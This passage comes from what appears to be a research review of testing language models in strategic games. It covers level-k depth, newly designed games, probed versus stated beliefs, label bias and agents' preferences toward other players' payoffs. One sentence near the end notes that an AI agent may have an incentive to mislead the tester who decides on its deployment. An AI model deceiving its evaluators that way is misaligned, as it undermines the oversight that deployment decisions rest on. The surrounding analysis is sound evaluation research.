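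| Agent | What the program tracks about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows its last move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows its last two moves | 27 |

A bot that usually cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move equally often, so the three-number forecast is useless against it, but the nine-number forecast shows that paper follows rock 90% of the time. None of the programs allowed for the possibility that the opponent might be predicting the agent, so Wang and colleagues classed all five as level 1. Other experiments test that label more directly.

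Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models beat people because they have larger opponent models. This is plausible for the cycling bot, but less so for the two moderately complex bots, where the gap was most striking. Those bots' moves depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied, which none of the forecasts track directly. The table of learned values does use both players' last moves, but the program for people has a table of the same size. However, the programs for the stronger models also update the values of moves the agent did not play, using what those moves would have earned. They can therefore learn about all three moves from each round instead of just one, which could explain much of the difference in speed.

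Rock-paper-scissors also makes it hard to distinguish learning from results from responding to a belief. If an agent updates the values of all three moves equally after every round, each value becomes that move's average payoff against the opponent's past choices. A best-responder that expects the opponent to repeat those frequencies calculates the same averages. The two agents would therefore make the same choices, although only the best-responder forms a belief about its opponent.

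Wang and colleagues say that a program can predict choices well without being the mechanism that produced them. They call the programs hypotheses and suggest looking inside the models for matching computations. Their comparisons support this caution. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as those of its own model, even though the programs store different amounts of detail about the opponent. The program for people was clearly worse at predicting the language models' choices, so the data support a difference between people and models more firmly than any particular account of it.

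The search may also have favoured familiar explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs after being prompted to act as an expert in behavioral game theory and to model human behavior. Learned values appeared in nearly all of the best programs it wrote for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps partly because of the research in its training data. The program for people also describes an average over hundreds of players, most of whom played one game. If some tracked the bot closely and others hardly at all, a simple program could fit the group without describing either kind of player.

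Changing the payoffs would help separate habit from prediction. Suppose an agent has learned to play paper against the bot that favours rock, and the tester announces that a win with paper will now score −1 instead of 3. Paper now averages −0.95 points a round, while rock still averages 0.10. A best-responder that understands and believes the announcement switches to rock at once, because its forecast of the bot hasn't changed. An agent that relies on learned values keeps playing paper until it has lost enough points to lower paper's learned value.

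## Language models in games built to reveal depth of reasoning

Wang and colleagues classed people and all four of their language models as level 1, but rock-paper-scissors is a poor game for telling levels apart. If level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again. The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test because every level above 0 defects. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out the same problem in a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure language models' levels. In a simple version, two players each claim part of a pool of 20 and get nothing if the claims exceed it. If level 0 claims 14, level 1 claims the remaining 6, and level 2 claims 14 again.

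### Ring games

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured depth of reasoning by arranging players in a ring, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and one neighbour's. Suppose players A, B, C and D each choose X or Y. A gets 10 for matching B, B for matching C, and C for matching D. Two versions of the game differ only in whether X or Y is dominant for D.

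A subject in D's seat only has to be rational to switch from X to Y between the versions. In C's seat, the subject must also believe that D is rational. B's seat also requires a belief about what C believes, and A's seat requires one more level of belief. The observer puts the same subject in all four seats and counts the switches.

This works if subjects ignore payoff changes further round the ring than they reason. Kneeland calls this assumption an exclusion restriction, but it differs from Kashaev and Salcedo's restriction of the same name. It is weaker than the assumptions behind other designs, and the observer doesn't need to know what a level-0 player would do. Kneeland found that 93% of human subjects were rational, 71% also believed that others were, 44% reasoned one step further, and 22% at least one more. A subject who switches in every seat could be either a Nash player or someone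 who reasons exactly four steps, so the game measures depth only up to the length of the ring.

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in a two-player game in which the opponent had a dominant action. GPT-4 chose the best reply to that action in 10% of plays with one set of payoffs and never with three others. With two of the four sets, GPT-4's two actions had the same average payoff, so a level-1 player would have chosen correctly about half the time. GPT-4's choices therefore don't fit level 1 either. It always chose correctly when the prompt stated the opponent's action.

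### Familiar games

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) tested later models on three well-known games. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level 1 player picks 33.3, a level 2 player picks 22.2 and a level 3 player picks 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. The second game was a set of 16 two-player guessing games. The third was the 11–20 money request game, in which two players each request and receive an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20.

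They collected 100 responses from each model and fitted both the level-k model and a cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The second model gives an average number of reasoning steps:

| Model | Beauty contest, target 2/3 | Beauty contest, target 4/3 | Guessing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
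| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The first three models reason at length before answering, and Kader and Lee conclude that training them to do so made strategic reasoning possible. But every model's estimated depth fell sharply when the target was 4/3, as the second column shows. The arithmetic is no harder with that target, since level 1 picks 66.7 and level 2 picks 88.9. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. If so, part of the depth measured in the usual version reflected familiarity with that game.

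The ranking also changed between games. In the money request game, o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet often appeared random or level 0, while Gemini Flash Thinking did at least as well as people. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that in human experiments, the choice of game can change a subject's measured depth enough to invalidate the measurement. They designed a new class of ring games in response.

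### A different number for every level

Zhang and Sarkar set out to build games that models would not have seen and in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Let a(0) be the level-0 action, a(1) the best response to it, a(2) the best response to a(1), and so on. A game is level-k distinguishable up to depth K if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. K is limited in any game with finitely many actions, because the sequence must eventually repeat an action.

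Their new game, Ring 11–20, has five players in a ring. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that number. A player also gets a bonus of 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. Level 0 ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Higher levels expect both neighbours to be one level lower, so they compare three options:

| Level | Expects neighbours to pick | 3 below | 7 above | Pick 20 | Best choice |
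|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | not allowed | 20 | 15 |

Levels 6 to 9 pick 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 picks 20, the same as level 0, so the game can distinguish levels only up to 9. The jump from 11 to 18 at level 4 is useful because a model that just kept subtracting 3 would pick 8 there, which is not the answer for any level.

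Zhang and Sarkar also altered three existing games, each of which separates levels 0 to 10:

- In the money request game, players now ask for 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 lower or 8 for being exactly 1 lower. The levels run 70, 68, 66, down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. A tie pays 6 each. Level 0 bids 0 and each level bids one more than the last.
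- In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims are too high, the lower claimant still gets 80% of its claim. This makes undercutting worthwhile, so the levels run 20, 19, 18, down to 11. Level 10 then claims 9, because a compatible claim of 9 beats 80% of 10.

Except for the last demand, these three sequences move in equal steps, so a model could extrapolate them without doing the reasoning. Only the ring game can show whether a model has done this.

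### Four recent models

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, along with Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was one level higher. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves but the prompt didn't mention levels. Each model played every combination 20 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the level described and then with the least noisy histories:

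| Model | Money request | Auction | Demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

The first figure in the ring column is good evidence against extrapolation. The researchers scored nine levels in that game. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be right on only the first three, or 33%, but Qwen and DeepSeek were right more than 85% of the time.

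Beyond level 4, Sonnet consistently played one level short, so its low scores do not mean that its reasoning was shallow. For example, against a level-5 opponent in the money request game, it would expect the opponent to ask for 62 instead of 60, and would ask for 60 instead of 58. Its answers kept changing as the opponent's level rose, which would not have happened if it had reached a limit at level 4. Each step it wrote was usually a correct best response, but it wrote too few steps. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents in words up to level 3 and named the level number from level 4 on, so the error may come from how Sonnet read the new wording.

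These tests measure how deeply a model can reason when it is told how deeply its opponent reasons, but not which level it would use without that information. A model that answers correctly at every depth is following the same rule throughout, which is to choose the best response to the opponent described.

### When the answer key leaves out noise

Zhang and Sarkar report that accuracy fell sharply when models had to infer the opponent's level from its history, especially in the auction and the demand game. Their formula for generating the histories suggests a different explanation for the drop. The simulated opponents usually made the best choice for their level but sometimes made another, with worse choices less likely. However, the correct answer was the best response to an opponent that never deviates from that best choice.

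Under the formula, a level-3 bidder in the auction bids 3 about 63% of the time, 4 about 23% and 5 about 9%. The correct bid in the answer key is 4, which earns 5.0 on average against this opponent. A bid of 5 earns 5.9, because it also beats the bids of 4. The same calculation for all ten opponent levels shows that a player maximising its average payoff would match the answer key against one level and bid exactly one more than the key against eight. It would score 10%, or 90% if answers one level off counted as correct. The four models scored 10% to 18%, and 78% to 90% on the looser standard.

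In the demand game, a level-1 opponent claims 19 about 41% of the time and often claims a little less. Against this opponent, the answer key's claim of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a claim of 15 earns 10.5. A player maximising its payoff would not match the key at any level, and the models almost never matched it.

Similarly, Zhang and Sarkar note that in the money request game, the models fell back on asking for 70 in 64 of 80 trials against level-9 opponents, although the answer scored as correct was 50. But these opponents ask for 52 only about three quarters of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the 70 guaranteed by the models' choice.

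The ring game fits this explanation less well. A payoff maximiser would match the answer key slightly less than half the time, but the models matched it 55% to 66% of the time, so they sometimes replied to the opponent's most common number and ignored the rest. Still, good play against a noisy opponent would produce most of the drop in the auction and demand game. An observer who relied on the answer key would conclude that a careful best-responder in the auction reasons one level too deep.

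### Recalled or computed reasoning

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models recall a level of reasoning suited to the type of game instead of working one out. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, in 360 settings that combined six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five sampling temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, versions with and without instruction tuning, and three ways of framing the task.

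The two games were the beauty contest and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group receives 1.6 in total. A self-interested player contributes nothing, at least in the last round.

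Model size affected several results. Beauty contest guesses generally fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, which suggests deeper reasoning, though the 3-billion model was an anomaly. The 32-billion model broke the pattern by guessing 44.44 at every temperature. In the public goods game, larger models settled at lower contributions, although their opening contributions didn't depend on size. They also responded more to what others gave. When the prompt stated the others' average contribution, the 1.5-billion model raised its own by 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each extra token in that average, and the 32-billion model by 0.47 to 0.70, close to the human range.

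Teo treats this last response as a measure of strategic depth, but that is hard to justify. In a single round, contributing nothing is the best response whatever the others do, so a self-interested player at any level above 0 would always contribute nothing. Matching others' contributions looks more like a concern for fairness, which should be modeled as part of the player's payoffs.

People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas a player that reasoned backwards from the end would have stopped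 contributing in that round. Teo infers that the model recognises a type of game, such as one with no fixed end, and recalls a suitable level of cooperation.

The evidence fits this account but also fits others. A player who maximises the joint payoff would contribute in the last round, and so would one who likes to match what others give. Either could be computing its choices from payoffs that Teo did not assume. The sample prompt for the last-round test also announces the end of a ten-round game after listing results from only two rounds. If the actual prompts did the same, the model had reason to doubt the announcement.

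The constant guess of 44.44 is also ambiguous. It lies between level 0 and level 1 if level 0 picks 50, but it is level 2 for a player who starts from 100, because 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.44. The model may have computed this number or remembered it. Changing the target fraction from 2/3 to 1/2 would help show which, because a model that computes two steps down from 100 would then guess 25. In the public goods game, the tester could raise the return on each token from 0.4 to 1.2, which would make contributing everything the best choice for a self-interested player. Teo kept both the target fraction and the return fixed.

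Teo told the models to respond with "ONLY" a number, which may also have discouraged computation. Zhang and Sarkar told theirs to think step by step, and Qwen 3.6 27B, which is newer and slightly smaller than the largest model Teo tested, answered correctly in 86% of the ring trials where it knew the opponent's level. It is unlikely to have memorised the game, because Zhang and Sarkar had just invented it. Teo also notes that a benchmark of more capable models found that they do defect in the last round, and limits the claim about backward reasoning to the model sizes tested.

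### Estimating a mixture of rules

Teo found that raising the temperature spread a model's guesses around one level of reasoning, while human guesses cluster at several levels. An observer who finds several clusters still has to determine whether different agents use different rules or each agent switches between rules. Kline shows how many games the observer needs to tell.

One game can't settle this. A second shows whether anyone switches, because only a switcher will use Nash in one game and level 1 in the other. But two games aren't enough to identify more complicated mixtures. Kline gives this example:

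| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 16% of subjects, Nash 65% of the time | 30% of subjects, Nash 30% of the time |
| Type 2 | 84% of subjects, Nash 40% of the time | 70% of subjects, Nash 50% of the time |
| Nash in both games | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Nash in one game only | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Level 1 in both games | 32.2% | 32.2% |

A third game distinguishes the two populations, since 9.8% of the first and 9.6% of the second would play Nash in all three. The observer would need tens of thousands of subjects to detect such a small difference reliably. In general, Kline's proof requires at least 2R − 1 games for R types, and each pair of rules must predict different actions in those games.

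Kline applied the method to 88 people who played the same 16 guessing games that Kader and Lee later gave to language models. In the first game, a player guesses a number from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses from 100 to 900 and aims for half the player's guess. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 500, the midpoint of the opponent's range, and so guesses 350. A level-2 player expects the opponent to guess 150 and so guesses 105. The equilibrium guess is 100. Someone who uses one step of unanchored reasoning could guess anything from 100 to 500. Many guesses of exactly 350 therefore suggest level-1 reasoning, while guesses spread evenly across the range suggest unanchored reasoning.

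The estimation chooses the types, and each type's probability of using each rule, to make the recorded guesses as likely as possible. It also penalises extra types, so that it doesn't fit a separate one to every subject. Kline's data supported five types, each of which used more than one rule. One type, 15% of subjects, used Nash 45% of the time and one step of unanchored reasoning 40% of the time. An earlier analysis had assigned subjects to a rule if they followed it exactly in at least seven of the 16 games. By that test, about 63% of this type would have been labelled Nash players, although they used other rules more than half the time.

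A single frozen agent counts as one type, so we only need to estimate how often it uses each rule. However, Kline assumes that these frequencies stay the same from game to game. Kader and Lee's results suggest that this is often false for language models, since o1-preview looked sophisticated in the beauty contest and close to random in the money request game.

### When the true rule is missing

An estimator returns whichever rule on its list fits best, even if the true rule isn't on the list. Kline warns that subjects who learn during an experiment could look like subjects who switch between rules at random, because the model doesn't account for learning.

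The original money request game is another example. Its equilibrium is a mixed strategy that asks for 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Kader and Lee's list included levels 0 to 4 and a random type, but not this strategy. If the random type picks all ten numbers equally often, an agent that played the equilibrium perfectly would be classified as 50% random, 20% level 4, 15% level 3, 10% level 2 and 5% level 1. The mistake would be visible in the raw choices, because the agent would never ask for 11, 12, 13 or 14, while the fitted mixture predicts that it will do so a fifth of the time.

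An agent with one fixed rule can also look like one that switches. Suppose a maxmin agent plays 20 games, and its cautious action happens to be the level-1 choice in ten and the Nash choice in the other ten. If maxmin isn't on the list of candidate rules, the estimator will fit an agent that uses level 1 half the time and Nash the other half, and no choice in the record will contradict that result. The tester can expose the error by repeating each game. An agent that switches at random will vary its choice across repeats of the same game, while the maxmin agent will make the same choice every time. The tester can then add maxmin to the list and try a game where its prediction differs from those of both other rules.

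## Language models whose beliefs, labels and goals disturb the test

An estimator can infer the wrong decision rule for a language model even when its list of rules is complete, because the model's choices also depend on its beliefs and goals. Healy (2015) gives three explanations for why people playing a game may not play an equilibrium. They may care about more than their own money, hold wrong beliefs about each other, or fail to best-respond. Researchers have traditionally observed choices and fitted models built on one of these explanations. With language models, the wording of the prompt can also change the choice.

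### Wrong beliefs and unused beliefs

Suppose an agent's opponent plays Left 80% of the time, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6 | 2 |
| **Down** | 3 | 7 |

With an 80% chance of Left, Up averages 5.2 and Down 3.8, but the agent chooses Down. It may believe that Left has only a 60% chance, in which case Down is its best response. Or it may have correctly estimated 80% but given that estimate too little weight, moving it two thirds of the way back to 50% before choosing. Under either explanation, the agent would choose as if Left had a 60% chance in every payoff table, so the observer needs evidence about the belief itself rather than more tables.

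In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) collected such evidence from three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest games, each player had two actions and the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The model saw the payoffs and up to 30 past rounds against an opponent with fixed, hidden probabilities of playing each action.

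The researchers measured the model's belief about those probabilities by asking it and by using a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model just before it answers. They fitted the weights to predict the opponent's true probabilities in some games, then tested the probe on others. The probed beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones.

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the model would have earned by best-responding to each belief. Llama's average payoff was only 34.4% of the way from that of choosing at random to that of always choosing the better action. An agent that chose the better of two actions 67% of the time, regardless of the stakes, would do equally well. Best-responding to the probed belief would have recovered 96.2% of the payoff that Llama missed. They call this failure to turn beliefs into good choices the belief-action gap.

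Across the three models, best-responding to the probed belief raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure includes tiny gains, because a model that gives the worse action even a 1% probability falls short of the best response. The 34.4% figure is a better guide to the size of the problem.

The probe may also overstate what the model had worked out. A linear formula applied directly to the game's history and payoffs predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well, so the probe could mostly be detecting how often the opponent had played each action. The probe predicted the game's equilibrium much better than the formula did, but the payoff comparison didn't use those predictions. The results for stated beliefs matter because the model produced those estimates itself, and they showed the same gap.

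Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model released in March 2026. They had no access to its internal numbers, so they used its stated beliefs. The best action given those beliefs had a higher expected payoff than the model's own choice in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three. These figures leave out trials in which the model ignored a mistaken belief and chose well anyway, so its choices may have contradicted its stated beliefs more often.

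Part of the increase arises because fewer three-action games have a dominant action, so the agent more often needs a belief to choose correctly. When payoffs are random, one action dominates the other in half of two-action games, but one action dominates both others in only one in nine games with three actions per player. If all of GPT-5.4 mini's losses came from games without a dominant action, it lost payoff in 17% of those with two actions and 32% of those with three. That rate roughly doubles, whereas the rate across all games more than triples.

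A model could also fall short because it gives weight to its opponent's payoff. That alone is unlikely to explain Llama's results, because if Llama had weighted both payoffs equally, it would still have closed about 70% of the gap. To close only 34.4%, it would have had to weight the opponent's payoff nearly three times as heavily as its own.

### Whether the belief drives the choice

As with Jev, the belief an observer measures may not be the one that produced the choice. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by changing the models' internal numbers in the direction the probe associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials, the change moved the choice probabilities closer to those the model showed when that belief was true. Chance would give 50%, so the belief had only a little influence.

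Writing the probed belief into the prompt changed the choices much more, but did not consistently raise payoffs. Jev, by contrast, nearly always chose well once its prediction was in the prompt. The difference in tasks may explain this, since Jev only had to find the best reply to a single action, while these models had to average payoffs over two actions.

Sometimes a model chose well without any belief the researchers could find. In one condition, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to work out which. The probes were least accurate in this condition, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without identifying the type.

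The models' beliefs drifted away from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Llama at first revised its probed beliefs about the opponent's type by roughly the right amount, but later revised them too little. By round 10, the correlation between the three models' revisions and the correct ones had fallen below half its starting value. An observer who calculated what a rational agent would believe from the same history, instead of measuring the models' beliefs, would blame some of the resulting errors on the decision rule.

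### The letter on the action

Llama also showed a bias towards the letter A in the experiments. When the best response to its probed belief was action A, it often gave that action a probability above 90%. When the best response was B, it gave B a lower probability, which varied widely. Llama still favoured A when the researchers listed B first, so it was responding to the letter and not to the position.

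The exclusion restriction fails when a model's choice depends on the letters that label the actions. Swapping the letters doesn't change any action's payoff, so an agent that responded only to payoffs would choose the same action under its new letter.

The damage depends on how the bias works. If the agent simply gets a fixed bonus from choosing A, the bonus shifts both thresholds in the t statistic equally and cancels out. But suppose that 40% of the time, the agent picks whatever is labelled A without considering the payoffs. Otherwise it best-responds, and its rival's entry costs it 1:

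| Label on entering | Enters if rival surely out | Enters if rival surely in | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.500 | 0.159 | −1.00 |
| A | 0.700 | 0.495 | −0.54 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.095 | −0.79 |
| Average of A and B | 0.500 | 0.295 | −0.54 |

Averaging over both labellings, as Yang and colleagues did with option order, makes the agent look neutral between the letters but doesn't recover the true effect of −1. In the averaged data, the bias appears as random choice, which still weakens the measured response to the rival. The tester can detect the problem by making the payoff from entry extremely low. A best-responder with a fixed bonus for A would stop entering, while this agent would still enter 40% of the time when entry was labelled A.

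GPT-5.4 mini had a similar bias towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed almost none. Letting a model reason is therefore a sensible precaution if the deployed agent will reason too, but otherwise the test would be measuring a different agent from the one deployed.

### The story around the payoffs

Changing the story can have the same effect as changing a letter. Sobotka and colleagues rewrote their games as decisions by the chief executive of a firm, keeping the payoffs and history the same. The smaller models became substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy. The researchers measured beliefs, not choices, in this version, but a best-responder whose belief changes will often choose differently, which would also break the exclusion restriction.

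Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, measured the effect of wording on choices. In one of their games, two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids x against a bid of y earns

2x/(x + y) − x

In equilibrium both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both lowered their bids to 0.1, they would still split the resource equally, but each would earn 0.9. Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt:

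- When told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents converged to the equilibrium.
- When told to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.
- When the prompt kept the goal of maximising the total but explained how lower bids would help both agents, they lowered their bids and approached the highest joint payoff.

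Only the first prompt states a different objective. The other two describe the same kind of payoffs but lead to different play, so the added text affected choices without changing the stated objective. Besides explaining the benefit of cooperating, this text included instructions to bid below the equilibrium as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. In one round, an agent kept its bid at 0.1 against a bid of 0.2 and earned 0.57. A bid of 0.43 would have earned 0.94 if the opponent had not changed its bid. Accepting the lower payoff is weak evidence that Gemini prefers cooperation, since it had been instructed to stick to that strategy.

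A prompt that doesn't mention the number of rounds leaves part of the game undefined. Yao and colleagues report that their agents then moved unpredictably between short-term and long-term play. People also respond strongly to the prospect of further rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which people cooperated 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma lasting exactly two rounds, and 27% of the time when each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another, which also averages two rounds. A model that cooperates in what the tester considers a one-round game may be acting as if more rounds will follow.

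### Payoffs the agent did not adopt

Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. The agent's best responses are therefore:

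| Weight w on partner's payoff | If partner cooperates | If partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | defect | defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | defect | cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | cooperate | cooperate |

When w is above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. Two such agents who both cooperate are playing the only equilibrium of the game defined by their own preferences, but an observer who trusts the stated payoffs would conclude that they had rejected equilibrium. The threshold depends on the payoffs and is about 0.64 for those used by Zheng and colleagues (100, 65, 35 and 10).

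Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, makes this objection to laboratory experiments in general. An experimenter controls the rules and the material rewards, which Weibull calls the game protocol. A game also includes the players' preferences, which experimenters had usually assumed rather than measured. Weibull argues that most claims to have refuted equilibrium were therefore premature.

His example is a bargaining game in which a proposer either splits some money equally or offers a 90/10 split, and the responder can reject the unequal offer and leave both with nothing. Proposers often choose the equal split, and researchers first took such results as evidence against backward induction. But predicting an unequal split requires five assumptions: the responder prefers 10% to nothing, the proposer prefers 90% to half, each acts on these preferences, and the proposer knows what the responder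 will do. If the responder would rather get nothing than accept 10%, backward induction predicts an equal split.

Yao and colleagues estimate the weight an agent puts on others' payoffs. If two agents in their resource game both use a weight θ and bid the same amount, the equilibrium bid is (1 − θ)/2, so bids of 0.1 would imply a weight of 0.8. But in the rule they fitted to their agents' behaviour, the weight shrinks as the last round approaches and drops after the other agent bids high. A self-interested agent that cooperates only while its partner can still reward it would behave this way, whereas a stable concern for the other agent would not fade as the game neared its end. θ may therefore describe the agent's strategy rather than its payoff.

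Training might also change what a model values. In Teo's public goods games, instruction-tuned models settled at contributions about 1.6 tokens higher (out of 20) than models without the tuning, even though the stated payoffs were the same. The tuning may have given the models some concern for the group, or made them more inclined to do what the prompt seemed to call for.

### Asking people what they want and expect

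Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured preferences and beliefs directly. He measured how much a subject valued a pair of payments by offering a choice between that pair and a lottery with a very good outcome and a very bad one. The value was the chance of the good outcome at which the subject was indifferent between the two. He measured beliefs in a similar way, with choices between lotteries and bets on the opponent's action. He paid each subject for one randomly selected decision, so they had a reason to answer every question honestly.

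In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid $10 each and mutual defection $5, while a lone defector got $15 and the other player $1. Healy obtained usable results for 144 people, of whom 45 cooperated:

| By their own answers | People who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Cooperating was the best response | 24 |
| Defecting was dominant | 18 |
| Defecting was the best response to their belief, but not dominant | 3 |

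Unusual preferences therefore explain about half of the cooperation. Misjudging their opponents cannot explain why the 18 people who reported that defection was dominant cooperated, because no belief about their opponents would have made cooperation worthwhile. Healy interprets their choice as a sign that they valued the act of cooperating, regardless of the outcome.

A single weight on the partner's payoff is also too simple, because about 20% of subjects wanted to match their partner, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. No positive weight produces that pattern in Healy's game or in the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model that Yao and colleagues fitted can produce it, because a second term penalises an agent for acting differently from the others.

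One player's unusual preferences can also change what is rational for others. In Healy's centipede game, two players take turns to end the game or pass. In one version, a player who passed typically risked $1 to gain $5, so a selfish player would pass if the other player's chance of passing next was above one in six. At about 44% of decision points, the player's reported preferences made passing dominant, and no game in the final period ended within the first three moves. When passing risked $2 to gain $1, that share fell to 9%, and over two thirds of games ended within two moves. A self-interested agent that passes may therefore be right to believe that some partners are generous.

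### Using these remedies on language models

*Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2017), a set of slides from an earlier version of the project, lists two "insurmountable obstacles" to measuring preferences: asking about a game can change how people play it, and people care about more than outcomes. In follow-up sessions without the questions, play differed significantly in only one of eight games.

If a tester asks a language model about its preferences in one conversation and has it play in another, the questions can't influence its choices. But its answers may then be only weakly related to those choices, as happened with Jev's predictions. Asking in the same conversation makes the two more likely to be related, but may change the choices. The tester can run the game both ways and compare the results, as Healy did.

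The obstacle about outcomes arises partly from how answers are rewarded. To measure how much someone values the act of cooperating, Healy would sometimes have to make that person cooperate as the reward for an answer. Opponents who knew this would change their expectations, which would change the game. A scripted opponent has no expectations, so a tester could offer a model this choice and carry it out. The remaining difficulty is that the model may give less weight to a script than to another player.

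Weibull proposes a similar approach for people, in which each subject plays against computer "clones" programmed with the preferences that the other subjects reported. This removes the incentive to misreport to influence an opponent, although Weibull warns that people may behave differently towards computers. Using clones would not remove an AI agent's incentive to mislead the tester, who decides whether to deploy it.

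Payment is harder to replace. Healy's subjects had a reason to answer honestly because they wanted the money. A tester can promise a model points but can't assume the model values them, because that is what the test is meant to determine.

A practical alternative is to let the model alone decide between outcomes. For the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the tester can offer two choices. In the first, the model can give each player 3, or take 5 and leave the other player nothing. In the second, it can give each player 1, or take nothing and give the other player 5. An agent that values the other player's payoff at more than 2/3 of its own picks 3 each, then gives the other player 5. If an agent picks the larger payoff for itself both times but cooperates in the game, concern for the other player's payoff can't explain its cooperation, just as it couldn't for Healy's 18 cooperators.

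Even these choices may not carry over to the game. Weibull cites experiments by Falk and colleagues in which how willing responders were to reject an unequal offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. A model may likewise value a payoff of 3 each differently when mutual cooperation produces it than when the model picks it from a list. The tester should also use the same labels and story in both tasks, then repeat both tasks with other labels and stories. Testing one game is not enough, since Healy found no correlation between people's failures to best-respond in different games.

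Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem either. Sobotka and colleagues could fit and check their probes because they knew the opponent's true strategy, but a tester doesn't know in advance what a model values.

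## Pricing algorithms whose costs are hidden

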